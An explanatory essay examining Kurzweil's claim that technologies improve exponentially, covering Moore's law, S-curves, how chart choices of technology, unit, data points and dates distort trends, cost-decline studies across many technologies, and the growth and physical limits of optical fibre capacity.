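# Exponential trends beyond computing: communication, miniaturisation, biotechnology and the limits of extrapolating them to AI

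## The claim that many technologies improve on one exponential pattern

For many decades computers have grown cheaper and faster by a fairly steady percentage each year. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who developed early text-recognition software and later worked on AI at Google, argues that DNA sequencing, data storage, communication and miniaturisation follow the same pattern, because each generation of tools helps engineers build the next. He calls this pattern the law of accelerating returns and uses it to forecast the year in which computers will match human intelligence. The evidence is usually a set of charts, each showing a nearly straight rising line. To judge them, a reader needs some arithmetic and an understanding of how the argument gets from the lines to a date.

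### Exponential growth and the logarithmic chart

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage every year. At 50% a year, 100 becomes 150, then 225, then about 338: the percentage stays fixed while the yearly gain keeps getting bigger. The handiest way to express the rate is the doubling time, which follows from the yearly growth r (written as a fraction) and the natural logarithm, ln:

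doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + r)

A quantity that grows 50% a year doubles in ln 2 / ln 1.5 = 0.693 / 0.405, or about 1.7 years. At 10% a year, it doubles in about 7.3 years. Doubling every two years means growing about 41% a year. A cost that falls 20% a year halves in about 3.1 years.

Exponential growth can be slow or fast. A savings account at 2% interest grows exponentially. Over ten years, an exponentially growing quantity multiplies by 2.6 if it grows 10% a year, by 32 if it doubles every two years, and by 1,024 if it doubles every year.

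On a chart with an ordinary linear scale, most of an exponential trend is too small to see. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) gives the example of the internet, which grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years during the 1980s and from 20 million to 80 million in two years a decade later. Hardly anyone outside the field noticed the first rise, but everyone noticed the second. On an axis that reaches 80 million, the first rise takes up less than a thousandth of the height. On a logarithmic chart, each step up the axis is a multiplication, usually by ten, so the two rises have the same height. Steady exponential growth becomes a straight line whose slope gives the rate.

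The "knee of the curve" in an exponential trend is a product of how the graph is drawn. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, uses the term for the stage at which the trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. This knee moves if the vertical axis is stretched, and it disappears on a logarithmic axis, where the trend is a straight line.

### Moore's law

Moore's law, the best-known exponential trend in technology, is named after Gordon Moore, who in 1965 ran the research laboratories of the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. An integrated circuit puts many electronic components on a single piece of silicon, and in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) considered what number of components would minimise the cost of each one. Adding components spreads the price of the silicon and its package over more of them, but past a certain point so many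 circuits are faulty that the cost per component rises again. The lowest-cost number was then about 50 components. It had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975.

In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) examined what had driven the growth in the most complex chips since 1959. Under the yearly doubling, their component count should have grown about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, together 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called circuit and device cleverness, meaning designs that wasted less of the surface on wiring and on the gaps between components. He thought that chips could keep getting larger and lines finer at the same pace, but that cleverness could add only one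 more factor of four because the newest designs had little waste left to remove. He therefore expected growth in component count to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

People still quote both forms of Moore's law, often as if they concerned speed or price, but Moore counted components. He justified the slower rate by splitting the trend into its causes and considering how much further each could improve, not by how straight the line was. The Computer History Museum notes that his forecast became a self-fulfilling prophecy and a driving principle of the chip industry.

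### S-curves and paradigm shifts

In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, Kurzweil divides the life of any single method into three phases: slow growth, rapid growth, and a levelling-off as the method matures. On a chart with linear scales, these phases form a stretched S, called an S-curve. The slow and rapid phases are parts of the same exponential, so while they last nobody can tell from the curve alone how close the method is to its limit.

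In Kurzweil's account, progress continues through paradigm shifts, in which a new method replaces an exhausted one. As the old method levels off, research money moves towards possible successors, one of which has usually already found a small market. Engineers in the 1950s kept shrinking vacuum tubes until, by about 1960, they could not make them any smaller and keep the vacuum. By then, transistors were selling well in portable radios. Each new method starts its own S-curve, and overall growth becomes what Kurzweil calls a "cascade of S-curves".

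Kurzweil plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, using 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He counted five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 at the latest and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

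The picture of successive S-curves describes what happened in computing well, but it is a weaker reason to expect more of the same than it looks. Suppose that each method improves a thousandfold before it levels off. Three in a row give a billionfold improvement, and on a long enough timescale the steps look like one line. But that line is straight only if each successor arrives on time and improves by a similar multiple. If one comes ten years late, the chart has a ten-year plateau. The shape of an S-curve doesn't imply that a successor will appear, so that expectation needs other support. The 2001 essay bases it partly on precedent (computing had already moved to a new method at least four times) and partly on a theory of evolution.

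### Kurzweil's thesis from 2001 to 2024

Kurzweil argues that an evolutionary process uses the best methods from one stage to create the next, so its rate of progress rises exponentially. He applies this to biological evolution and to technology, which he sees as its continuation. He also describes a second feedback, in which people invest more in improving a technology as it becomes better value for money, so the growth rate itself rises. He supports this with a small set of equations for computing.

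The essay then extends the claim beyond computer chips in a section titled "DNA Sequencing, Memory, Communications, the Internet, and Miniaturization". Kurzweil points out that magnetic storage improved largely through mechanical and electromagnetic advances, and that fibre optics and optical switching contributed much to communication. This matters to the argument because five charts would amount to only one piece of evidence if every curve simply reflected smaller transistors.

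The 2005 book has a section under the same heading and adds more fields. Kurzweil states that the power of information technologies doubles about every year and that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade. He also lists the resolution of brain scanning as an exponential trend. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, posted on the forum LessWrong, lists some of what the second chapter plots, including memory per dollar, processor speed, the size of the gene database GenBank, internet hosts and citations in nanotechnology. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who does not share Kurzweil's optimism, adds economic output and the number of mobile phones to the list in *The Singularity Is Far*.

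Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) states the law more narrowly, saying that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. His main evidence is now a single chart of the best price-performance of computers (calculations per second for a fixed sum) from 1939 to 2023. Kurzweil reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. That is some 13.5 doublings in about 18 years, or one every sixteen months, which is also the figure he gives. This is slower than the yearly doubling in the earlier texts, but it still multiplies price-performance by about 180 over a decade, compared with 1,024 for yearly doubling. The chart's vertical axis spans roughly eighteen factors of ten, so a machine with half the price-performance of the trend misses the line by less than 2% of the chart's height. The line can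 therefore look smooth even when progress is quite uneven.

### From the curves to a date for AI

Taken together, the essay and the books make an argument with five premises:

1. Many information technologies improve exponentially.
2. When one method reaches its limits, a new method takes over and continues the trend.
3. More and more fields become information technologies, and then join the pattern.
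4. The curves will continue.
5. Cheap enough computing, combined with knowledge of how the brain works, will yield human-level AI in a year that the curves allow us to calculate.

Many information technologies have a well-documented record of exponential improvement, but the choice of examples is disputed. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* praises the chapter for alerting readers to exponential change, but objects that Kurzweil seems to have cherry-picked his examples, since he leaves out many technologies that have broken the pattern.

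Kurzweil extends the pattern from electronics to medicine and the study of the brain by claiming that new fields keep becoming information technologies. In an oral history for the Computer History Museum (2013), he said that the trend holds for anything whose information content one can measure. In Scientific American he wrote that biology is becoming an information technology and so falls under the law, and he told Fortune that "everything is ultimately becoming information technology". This argument risks being circular. If a field that fails to improve exponentially merely counts as one that has not become an information technology yet, no field can be a counterexample. The premise needs a test for what counts as an information technology that someone can apply before looking at the growth rate. Measurable information content is a start, and it fits a DNA sequence well, but it is much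 less clear what it implies for a course of treatment, where the patient's body has to respond at its own pace.

Critics often compare exponential trends to rabbits in Australia, which multiplied until food and space ran short. Kurzweil replies that an evolutionary process draws on its own growing stock of tools and the variety of its surroundings, which are relatively unbounded, and that computing will not approach the physical limits of matter and energy this century. On that basis he wrote that "we can confidently predict its continuation". Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, objected in 2011 that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law. Kurzweil (2011) replied in *Kurzweil responds* with an analogy to thermodynamics, where each particle moves unpredictably but the gas as a whole obeys simple rules.

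The comparison with a gas doesn't carry over very well to technology. Averaging works for a gas because a litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, which move almost independently. Kurzweil's 2001 computing chart had only 49 machines, built by people who watched what their competitors were doing.

The last premise links computing power to human-level intelligence. Kurzweil calls sufficient computing power "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for such intelligence. Software is also needed, and his preferred way to get it is to scan the brain in fine detail and copy its design. This is why his curves include brain scanning, which lets him treat the software problem as another trend to extend. Allen disputed this step. According to the research group AI Impacts, in its summary *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, he argued that the software requires a detailed scientific understanding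 of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or an equivalent built from scratch, and that the understanding is unlikely to arrive by 2045. A sharper scan is not the same as a better theory of what the scan shows. Kurzweil sometimes leaves the brain out of his argument. When Science Friday asked why he had been right about AI when others were not, he pointed to the straight line on his graph of the price-performance of computation.

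The milestone being forecast also matters. Kurzweil predicts that a computer will pass the Turing test in 2029, meaning that human judges who exchange text messages with a machine and with people will be unable to tell which is which. Many forecasters prefer to ask about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Either milestone could be reached without the other. A system could transform industries while still being recognisable as a machine in conversation, and one that passes for human over text might change little if it is expensive to run or unreliable at long tasks.

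### A weak claim and a strong one

People who argue about these curves often defend different claims. The weak claim is that several technologies have gone through periods of exponential improvement, and the strong claim is that a general law guarantees the improvement will continue. Measured data can settle the weak claim field by field, because it is about the past. No amount of such data can establish the strong claim, which needs a cause that operates in every field and keeps operating. A single information technology that stalled for good, with no successor, would refute the strong claim but not the weak one.

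The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) drew a similar line. He described a "core claim" of accelerating change, that technology feeds on itself and so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The "strong claim" is that progress follows smooth curves, which would let us predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. He argued that one claim could be true without the other. If machines exceed human intelligence and take over the research, progress should speed up, and a version of Moore's law fitted to human engineers would then underestimate it. Someone can therefore expect AI very soon and still reject the strong claim.

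Most practical forecasting assumes that a trend which has held for a few decades will probably hold for some years more, within a margin of error that we can estimate from past trends. This assumption doesn't depend on a law of evolution, but forecasters do need an unbiased record of how often such trends have slowed, sped up or stopped.

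## Asking how the curves and their units were chosen

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compares the price records of coal, nuclear plants and solar panels, which all supply electricity. After inflation, coal costs about what it did in 1890, and its price has stayed within a factor of about three for 150 years. Electricity from American nuclear plants became two or three times more expensive. Solar panels became about 2,330 times cheaper per watt of capacity between 1956 and 2013. Someone who plots only solar panels will see a steep, steady fall, but can't infer from it how the prices of technologies change in general.

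A chart-maker chooses the technology, the unit (speed or price, peak or typical value), the data points, and the start and end dates of the series. Each choice can make a trend look faster or steadier than it was, even if every number is correct, so it helps to ask about all four before reading the slope of any line.

### Which technologies are on the chart

Farmer and Lafond wanted to know how accurately past costs predict future ones. They began with 66 cost series, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute, and say they chose them mainly by availability. For each series they calculated the average yearly decrease in the natural logarithm of the cost, which can be called the log rate. A log rate of 0.10 means that the cost falls by 1 − e^(−0.10), or about 9.5%, a year.

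They then kept a series only if a statistical test gave reasonable evidence that the cost was falling. Thirteen series failed, including nuclear electricity, crude oil, petrol, maize and cane sugar. A series could fail even if its cost fell. Brazilian ethanol became about 5% cheaper a year, but so erratically that chance could explain the decline.

The 53 technologies that remain fall into two groups. Five have log rates between 0.36 and 0.84: transistors, hard disks, laser diodes (the small lasers used in fibre-optic links), DNA sequencing and DRAM, the main working memory of computers. The other 48 have log rates of 0.12 or less.

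| Technology | Log rate | Yearly fall in cost | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 57% | 0.8 years |
| Hard disks | 0.58 | 44% | 1.2 years |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 39% | 1.4 years |
| DRAM | 0.45 | 36% | 1.5 years |
| Laser diodes | 0.36 | 30% | 1.9 years |
| Polyester fibre | 0.12 | 11% | 5.8 years |
| Solar panels | 0.10 | 10% | 6.9 years |
| Milk (US) | 0.02 | 2% | 35 years |

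The median survivor became about 7% cheaper a year, a rate that halves its cost in roughly ten years. A set of curves for only chips, disks and sequencing therefore covers just the top tenth of the table.

Dropping the 13 suits the question Farmer and Lafond asked. Someone who wants to forecast the price of solar panels already knows that they have been getting cheaper, and needs to know how far off such forecasts tend to be. The same table is misleading as evidence that technologies in general improve exponentially, because the selection guarantees that result. The relevant count for that claim is 53 out of 66, and even that share is probably too high, since people rarely keep long price records for products that failed.

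The test also poses a small problem for forecasters. It used each full series, including the years the forecasts were later supposed to predict, so a forecaster partway through a series could not have known that it would qualify. Farmer and Lafond report that their basic results change little when they remove parts of the data.

### Estimates for the whole patent system

About two-thirds of the 66 series are chemicals and metals, so the table is not a representative sample of technology. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) tried to cover nearly everything by sorting about five million American patents, granted between 1976 and 2015, into 1,757 domains. Patents in the same domain share both an American and an international patent class, a pairing meant to capture what an invention does and the knowledge it draws on.

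By their estimates, almost 83% of the domains improve by less than 25% a year, and more than 60% by less than 12.5%. Only 201 exceed 36.5% a year, the rate they use for Moore's law. Mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment is the slowest, at 1.9%, and software for managing computer networks is the fastest, at 228.8%. In the version they published later, the rates range from 2% to 216%, according to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, and the overall pattern is the same.

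Hardly any of these rates come from measured performance. Direct measurements existed for 30 technologies, which account for less than 15% of the patents. Singh and colleagues inferred the rest from citations. Patents cite earlier patents, which links them into a network, and a patent is central if many of the citation paths between other patents run through it. The authors adjusted each patent's centrality for its age and field, then averaged it over the domain to get a number X between 0 and 1. Fitting the 30 measured technologies gave them this formula:

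estimated yearly improvement = e^(6.22X − 4.97) × a correction factor

Raising X by 0.1 multiplies the estimate by about 1.9. Across the measured technologies, an earlier version of the centrality measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the improvement rate. That is respectable for the distribution as a whole, but estimates for single domains can still be far off. For magnetic data storage, the formula gives 19.5% a year. In Farmer and Lafond's table, the cost of hard disks fell 44% a year, so a dollar bought nearly 80% more storage each year. The differences in periods and definitions are probably too small to explain a gap of that size.

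The formula also cannot produce zero or a negative number, so it shows every domain as improving, whatever the citations look like. This method could not identify a domain that, like nuclear power, failed to improve. Singh and colleagues assume steady exponential improvement, based on earlier research, and estimate its speed. Their distribution is good evidence that fast improvement is rare, but not that every domain improves.

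### Slow technologies and a stalled one

Vaclav Smil, who writes on the history of energy and materials, makes a similar case from direct measurements in *Moore's Curse*, published in IEEE Spectrum. American maize yields have risen about 2% a year since 1950. The efficiency of steam turbogenerators rose about 1.5% a year over the twentieth century. Indoor lighting improved 2.6% a year between 1881 and 2014, and the fuel economy of new American cars improved 2.5% a year between 1973 and 2014. The energy needed to make a tonne of steel fell about 1.7% a year from 1950 to 2010. Smil complains that the electronics industry has led people to expect its pace of improvement everywhere.

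Most of these examples count against a fast law rather than an exponential one, since a steady 2% a year is still exponential growth.

Intercontinental travel is a stronger counterexample. Its speed rose 5.6% a year, from about 35 km/h for the large ocean liners of 1900 to 885 km/h for the Boeing 707 in 1958. That rise included a switch from ships to aircraft, which looks just like one of Kurzweil's paradigm shifts. The growth then stopped, and the Boeing 787 cruises only a few percent faster than the 707. Had the old rate continued, passengers in 2014 would have been crossing oceans at close to 20,000 km/h.

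### Which unit the chart uses

Flying became much safer and cheaper after 1958, so how much progress aviation appears to have made depends on the unit. Farmer and Lafond call finding units that keep their meaning over time a ubiquitous problem. A series of television prices understates progress because it leaves out improvements in the picture. A series of electricity costs also understates progress when power stations spend money on becoming cleaner and safer, because it includes the expense but not the benefit.

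Progress in computing can be measured in many units, and they have not all grown at the same rate. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that "every aspect of information and information technology" was growing exponentially. Muehlhauser and Rieber checked several of these aspects in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*. Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, left its exponential trend in 2004. The number of transistors per chip kept growing, as manufacturers put several processors on one chip, and so did calculations per dollar. Growth in memory per dollar slowed. Smil (2023) reports in *Tech Progress Is Slowing Down* that the performance of the best processors grew 52% a year between 1986 and 2003, 23% a year between 2003 and 2011, and less than 4% a year between 2015 and 2018.

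Kurzweil usually plots calculations per dollar. Muehlhauser and Rieber think this is perfectly reasonable, since most buyers care about how much computing they get for their money, not how the processor is designed. The choice becomes suspect only if the unit changes whenever growth stalls. Someone who plots clock speed until 2004, transistor counts for the next decade and graphics chips after that can always show a rising line.

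The choice of unit matters less over very long periods. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus calculated that computers had improved on calculation by hand by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard. The two figures differ 45-fold, but that is only between five and six doublings on top of about 41. Over ten or fifteen years, the period that matters for most forecasts, a poor choice of unit can easily determine whether a curve shows rapid growth or none.

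### Which data points the chart keeps

Steve Jurvetson, a venture capitalist who has extended Kurzweil's computing chart, explains in *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) that each dot is "the frontier of computational price performance of the day". The chart is therefore a record series, which keeps only the points that beat all earlier ones. Keeping only records makes sense because a single company's product line often levels off while a competitor carries the technology further, and Singh and colleagues define long-term improvement by record-breaking points for that reason.

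But a record series can never get worse. Floods in Thailand destroyed several hard-disk factories in October 2011, and storage became more expensive for a while. A series of record low prices leaves out those months, so the setback appears only as a wider gap between two dots, and a line drawn through the dots hides it. Record series also hide longer-lasting declines. Concorde carried passengers at about twice the speed of sound from 1976 until 2003, so a record series for airliner speed jumps in 1976 and stays at that level, although passengers can no longer fly that fast.

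Records also depend on the number of attempts. If manufacturers release more models each year, the best one will tend to be further above the average, even if the average doesn't change. This might account for a factor of a few in a curve's growth, but it cannot explain a millionfold improvement.

Mixing record points with ordinary ones causes a different distortion. The roboticist Hans Moravec plotted the speed of a wide range of computers, good and bad, and noted that the spread narrowed in the 1990s, probably because competition drove weak machines off the market. A mailing-list message, *Re: REVIEW: Kurzweil talk*, pointed out that the dots for those years sat near the top of what had been a wide band. A curve fitted through all the dots bends upwards as the weak machines disappear, even if the best machines stay on a straight line.

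The end of a trend line sometimes rests on very few data points, or none. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a LessWrong post, extends Kurzweil's twentieth-century chart to 2023 by adding one graphics card. It then compares two forecasts for 2030, in which computing becomes either about ten times or nearly a thousand times cheaper. A single hand-picked card is weak evidence for preferring the second. Kurzweil's 2005 chart of clock speed used an industry projection for 2001 to 2016, and according to Muehlhauser and Rieber, actual speeds fell well short of it.

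### When the series starts and ends

The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out that Moore's 1965 graph had only four real data points, for 1962 to 1965. A fifth, for 1959, marked a single component from before integrated circuits existed. Those three doublings were the start of a famous trend, but many other short runs of growth must have looked just as good at the time and have since been forgotten.

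A curve's end date can hide a later slowdown, as with DRAM. For about 20 years, a new generation of chips arrived every three years with four times the capacity of the last, which means capacity doubled every 18 months. From 1998 it doubled only every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled just once. Extending the earlier trend from 1998 to 2010 would have predicted a 256-fold increase, but the actual increase was 32-fold.

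Chart-makers don't have to intend any of this. The chemical series in Farmer and Lafond's data stop abruptly because they come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, a year before an oil crisis raised the cost of many raw materials. Rik Blok's *Trends in Computing (2011)* tracked the prices of computer parts and described the trends in a text written between 1993 and 2011. He kept collecting data until 2021, by which time the trends had slowed dramatically, and in 2025 he added a note warning readers.

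The choice of start date also affects the growth rate. Nordhaus found a major break around the Second World War, after which computing improved much faster. A line fitted from 1900 averages the slow and fast periods, so its slope is wrong for both. The simplest check is to move both ends of a series by five or ten years and see whether the growth rate stays about the same.

### Tuomi's challenge and Kurzweil's reply

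In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi compared the many versions of the law then in circulation with the evidence for them. He argued that people had stretched Moore's statement about chip manufacturing to cover processor performance, the economics of computing and even social development. According to the economist Arnold Kling's summary, whichever version one takes, the data tend to show a doubling time longer than the popular 18 months, perhaps closer to three years. Over 30 years, the shorter doubling time gives a millionfold improvement and the longer one a thousandfold improvement, a difference Kling thought very significant for Kurzweil's forecasts.

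Kurzweil replied that if Tuomi was right, two computers he gave as examples "never really existed". The first was a machine he had used at MIT in 1967, which cost several million dollars and ran a quarter of a million instructions per second. The second was one he had recently bought for $2,000, which ran a billion instructions per second.

The comparison supports Kurzweil's side of the argument on price-performance over that period. If the MIT machine cost $4 million and Kurzweil bought the other in about 2003, instructions per dollar rose eight-million-fold in 36 years, doubling every 19 months. Doubling every three years would have produced only about a 4,000-fold rise.

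But two endpoints can't show what happened in between, and Tuomi also disputed that the growth was regular. Kurzweil accused him of trying to prove that information technology grows linearly, which Tuomi had not said. Muehlhauser and Rieber trace the quarrel to the word "exponential", which Tuomi used to mean growth at a constant rate and Kurzweil used loosely for growth that multiplies many times over. A technology whose doubling time swings between one year and three is exponential only in the loose sense, so its trend can't be used to calculate when it will reach a given level.

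### The chart of historical milestones

Choosing which points to plot distorts a trend most when there is no quantity to measure. Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity" plots major events, from the origin of life to the computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line, which Kurzweil takes as evidence that evolution and then technology have been accelerating all along. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier objected in Edge's *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000) that such trends might be a game of connect-the-dots with arbitrary milestones.

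The journalist Kevin Drum noticed that the line stopped about 30 years before the present. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), he extended it to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied that extending a line on a chart with a logarithmic time axis is invalid because such an axis cannot reach into the future, and that he meant the chart only to show past acceleration. He repeated the point in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), his reply to the technology writer Kevin Kelly.

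This refutes Drum's extension, but a deeper problem remains. Kelly, in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, argued that the chart would have looked the same to someone drawing it in 1800, or at almost any other date. Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) tries this for 1906. It lists the printing press at 450 years earlier, the steam engine at 200, the railway at 100, the telegraph at 70, the telephone at 30 and radio at 12. The gap from each event to the next is between 0.3 and 0.6 of the event's age. Whenever gaps are a roughly constant fraction of age, the points fall near a straight line that runs down towards the present, whatever date is taken as the present. People who remember recent events in more detail than distant ones will produce such a list even if the events themselves did not accelerate.

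The post also objects that halving or doubling a value hardly moves a point on such a chart. It adds that Kurzweil treats the telephone, electricity and radio as one event, and that the points would no longer fit the line if he split them into three.

Much of Kurzweil's data came from the physicist Theodore Modis, who had combined thirteen sources into 28 milestones, so Kurzweil did not simply invent a list to suit himself. Pooling lists evens out the compilers' individual tastes, but it can't remove a bias they all share, and they all looked back from the late twentieth century.

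Modis himself rejects Kurzweil's conclusion. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) fitted two curves to the milestones. The exponential curve implied five new milestones between 2009 and 2021, but he counted none. The other curve, which levels off, put the next milestone in about 2033. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) used a new collection of events, partly from ChatGPT, and counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone on a par with the internet. That date falls between the two curves' forecasts. He acknowledges that choosing milestones is inherently subjective, and his change of count illustrates how the data can change when a compiler reconsiders which events were important.

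### What counts as an information technology

Kurzweil's early statements were broad. In MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he wrote that "technological change is at least exponential". His later version covers only information technologies, so maize, steel and aircraft would not be counterexamples. This narrowing is fair as long as growth rates aren't used to decide which technologies count as information technologies.

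Existing classifications can be used to test this, because other people drew them up for other purposes. Farmer and Lafond sorted their technologies into six sectors. The five fastest of the surviving technologies are all four in hardware and the only one in genomics. Singh and colleagues used categories that economists had devised in 2001. Of the 174 domains under computers and communications, 106 (61%) exceed the rate for Moore's law, compared with 6% of all other domains.

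So the boundary is real, at least for equipment and software that store, send or process data. But it is only a strong tendency, since 68 of the 174 computing and communications domains improve more slowly than the Moore's law rate. Black-and-white televisions, which receive information, became only about 7% cheaper a year, although that figure ignores improvements in quality.

Problems arise when writers extend the label to new fields, and Muehlhauser and Rieber collected several examples. Peter Diamandis and Steven Kotler say in *Abundance* that almost every component of medicine is now an information technology and must therefore be on an exponential path. In *The Second Machine Age*, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee exempt batteries from exponential improvement on the grounds that they are chemical, not digital. But DNA sequencing, which has the highest rate in Farmer and Lafond's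 table, also relies on chemical reactions, so anyone who had applied that rule in advance would have excluded it.

The patent estimates give low growth rates for medicine, at 23% a year for medical diagnostics and 7% for the largest group of pharmaceutical patents. These figures are inferences with wide margins of error, but a field doesn't start to grow as fast as computer chips just because its practitioners use computers.

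## Checking the record of wired communication

Wired communication should be an easy case for Kurzweil's thesis, since sending bits down a cable is information technology on any definition. But charts of it often mix up four quantities: the capacity of a single fibre, the connection speed a customer can buy, the cost of carrying a bit, and the amount of traffic crossing the network. These have changed at different rates, and one can advance quickly while another lags for years.

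### From telegraph wires to optical fibre

The longest record comes from Koh and Magee, who published data in 2006 on how well people could store, move and process information. For wired transmission they used two functional performance metrics, which apply to any transmission technology and so allow a telegraph cable to be compared with an optical fibre. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) describes the first as speed in thousands of bits per second and the second as speed per kilometre per dollar, adjusted for inflation. Both series track record performance, from single cables through coaxial cables to optical ones.

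*The Progress in Wireless Data Transport* (Amaya and Magee, 2008) reports that the earlier study's measures of information technology improved by 19% to 37% a year, doubling every two to four years. The wired series went back about 150 years, and none of the measures had levelled off for long. That is good evidence for the weak claim. But Nagy and colleagues found that growth had sped up over time, so a single rate for the whole period is only an average. The data also stop soon after the fibre boom of the late 1990s, so they leave out what came next.

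### How fibre capacity grew

A fibre carries data as light, and the first obstacle was that glass absorbs light. Peter Winzer, an optical engineer then at Bell Labs, writes in a review of fibre's first fifty years that the glass of the mid-1960s lost about 1,000 decibels per kilometre, or roughly a fifth of the light in every metre. By the mid-1970s laboratories had cut the loss below one decibel per kilometre, and the best modern fibre loses half its light only after about 20 kilometres.

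Early systems still had to turn the light into an electrical signal, clean it up and send it out again about every 10 kilometres. The erbium-doped amplifier, invented in the late 1980s, removed this step by boosting the light directly. Because it boosts many wavelengths at once, engineers could send dozens of them down the same fibre, each with its own stream of data, without paying for separate equipment for each wavelength at each amplifier site. This is called wavelength-division multiplexing. Winzer reports that commercial systems then doubled their capacity every year for about five years.

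Putting more bits into each colour brought a further gain. Coherent optics does this by varying the strength, phase and polarisation of the light instead of switching it on and off. APNIC's *Chasing Shannon's limit* (2018) dates its commercial introduction to 2008.

Winzer's table of long-distance systems gives 3.4 Gbit/s for a single fibre in 1986 and about 70,000 Gbit/s in 2016. Capacity therefore grew by an average of 39% a year, doubling every 2.1 years, which is close to Moore's 1975 rate for chips. Published averages are worth checking, however. Nokia's *Meeting the demand for optical bandwidth over the next decade* reports a rise of more than a hundredfold over two decades and growth of 40% a year. A hundredfold rise in twenty years requires growth of only 26% a year, and 40% a year would have produced a rise of more than eight hundredfold.

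### Why a single fibre is nearly full

In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out the most data that a noisy channel can carry without errors:

capacity = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal power / noise power)

Bandwidth here means the range of frequencies in use. Because of the logarithm, a cleaner signal adds little capacity. For Winzer's typical signal, which is 25 decibels (about 316 times) stronger than the noise, the formula allows 8.3 bits per second for each hertz of bandwidth. Doubling that would take a signal 100,000 times stronger than the noise. To get there with clearer glass, manufacturers would have to cut the loss to 0.0005 decibels per kilometre, some 300 times lower than the best fibre has achieved.

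Operators also cannot keep raising capacity by turning up the lasers. Intense light slightly changes the optical properties of the glass (the Kerr effect), so signals distort themselves and their neighbours. Past a certain power, this distortion outweighs the benefit of a stronger signal. Engineers call the resulting ceiling on capacity the nonlinear Shannon limit, and the best experiments have come close to it.

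Yan Chao, an engineer on a Chinese research team, says in Mediasat's *Chinese engineers push fiber to 3.2 Pbps on commercial hardware* (2026) that standard commercial fibre tops out at around 100 Tbit/s in the two wavelength bands that long-distance systems use. That is growth of less than 4% a year from Winzer's figure of 70 Tbit/s for 2016. At the old rate of 39% a year, a fibre would now carry about 1,900 Tbit/s.

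Engineers can get around the limit by adding either wavelengths or separate paths for the light.

Japan's communications research institute, NICT, has gone furthest in widening the range of wavelengths used on ordinary fibre. NICT's *World Record* (2026) describes an experiment that sent 450 Tbit/s through 39 kilometres of fibre already installed in London, using five bands and more than four times the bandwidth of commercial systems. The record was 402 Tbit/s in 2024 and 430 Tbit/s in 2025, so it has been rising about 6% a year. Adding wavelengths can't raise it much further, because few usable ones remain.

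Yang, Aparecido and colleagues (2026), in *423.7 + 426.5 Tb/s GMI Bi-Directional HCF Transmission*, sent data through a hollow fibre, in which the light travels mostly through air. The fibre reflects so little light backwards that they could use the same wavelengths in both directions at once, for a total of about 850 Tbit/s over 60 kilometres. Using the second direction is a one-time gain, since a fibre has only two.

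Records above a petabit per second (1,000 Tbit/s) rely on sending light along several paths in one fibre. In October 2026 Yan's team sent 3.2 Pbit/s through 10.3 kilometres of fibre with 24 cores, the most anyone had sent with equipment that decodes the data in real time. That is about 133 Tbit/s per core, not much more than an ordinary fibre can carry, so most of the 32-fold improvement that Yan cites comes from having 24 cores. The overall record, according to Gameblog's *12 minutes, c’est le délai nécessaire à la Chine*, is 22.9 Pbit/s, which NICT reached in 2023 with 38 cores over 13 kilometres, decoding the data afterwards. Rates are lower over longer distances. NICT's *World Record Achieved in Transmission Capacity and Distance* (2025) reports 1.02 Pbit/s over 1,808 kilometres with 19 cores.

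A chart of capacity per fibre would show all this as the old trend continuing, since a strand with 24 cores still counts as one fibre. Winzer compares the change to chipmakers' switch to several processors per chip after clock speeds stalled. It might qualify as a paradigm shift in Kurzweil's terms, but a much weaker one than the move from copper to glass. Winzer calculated that to match that move, a successor to glass fibre would need to carry 10 Pbit/s from the start, have room to grow another ten-thousandfold, and run 2,500 kilometres between amplifiers. He concluded that nothing like it was "even theoretically in sight".

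### What it costs to carry a bit

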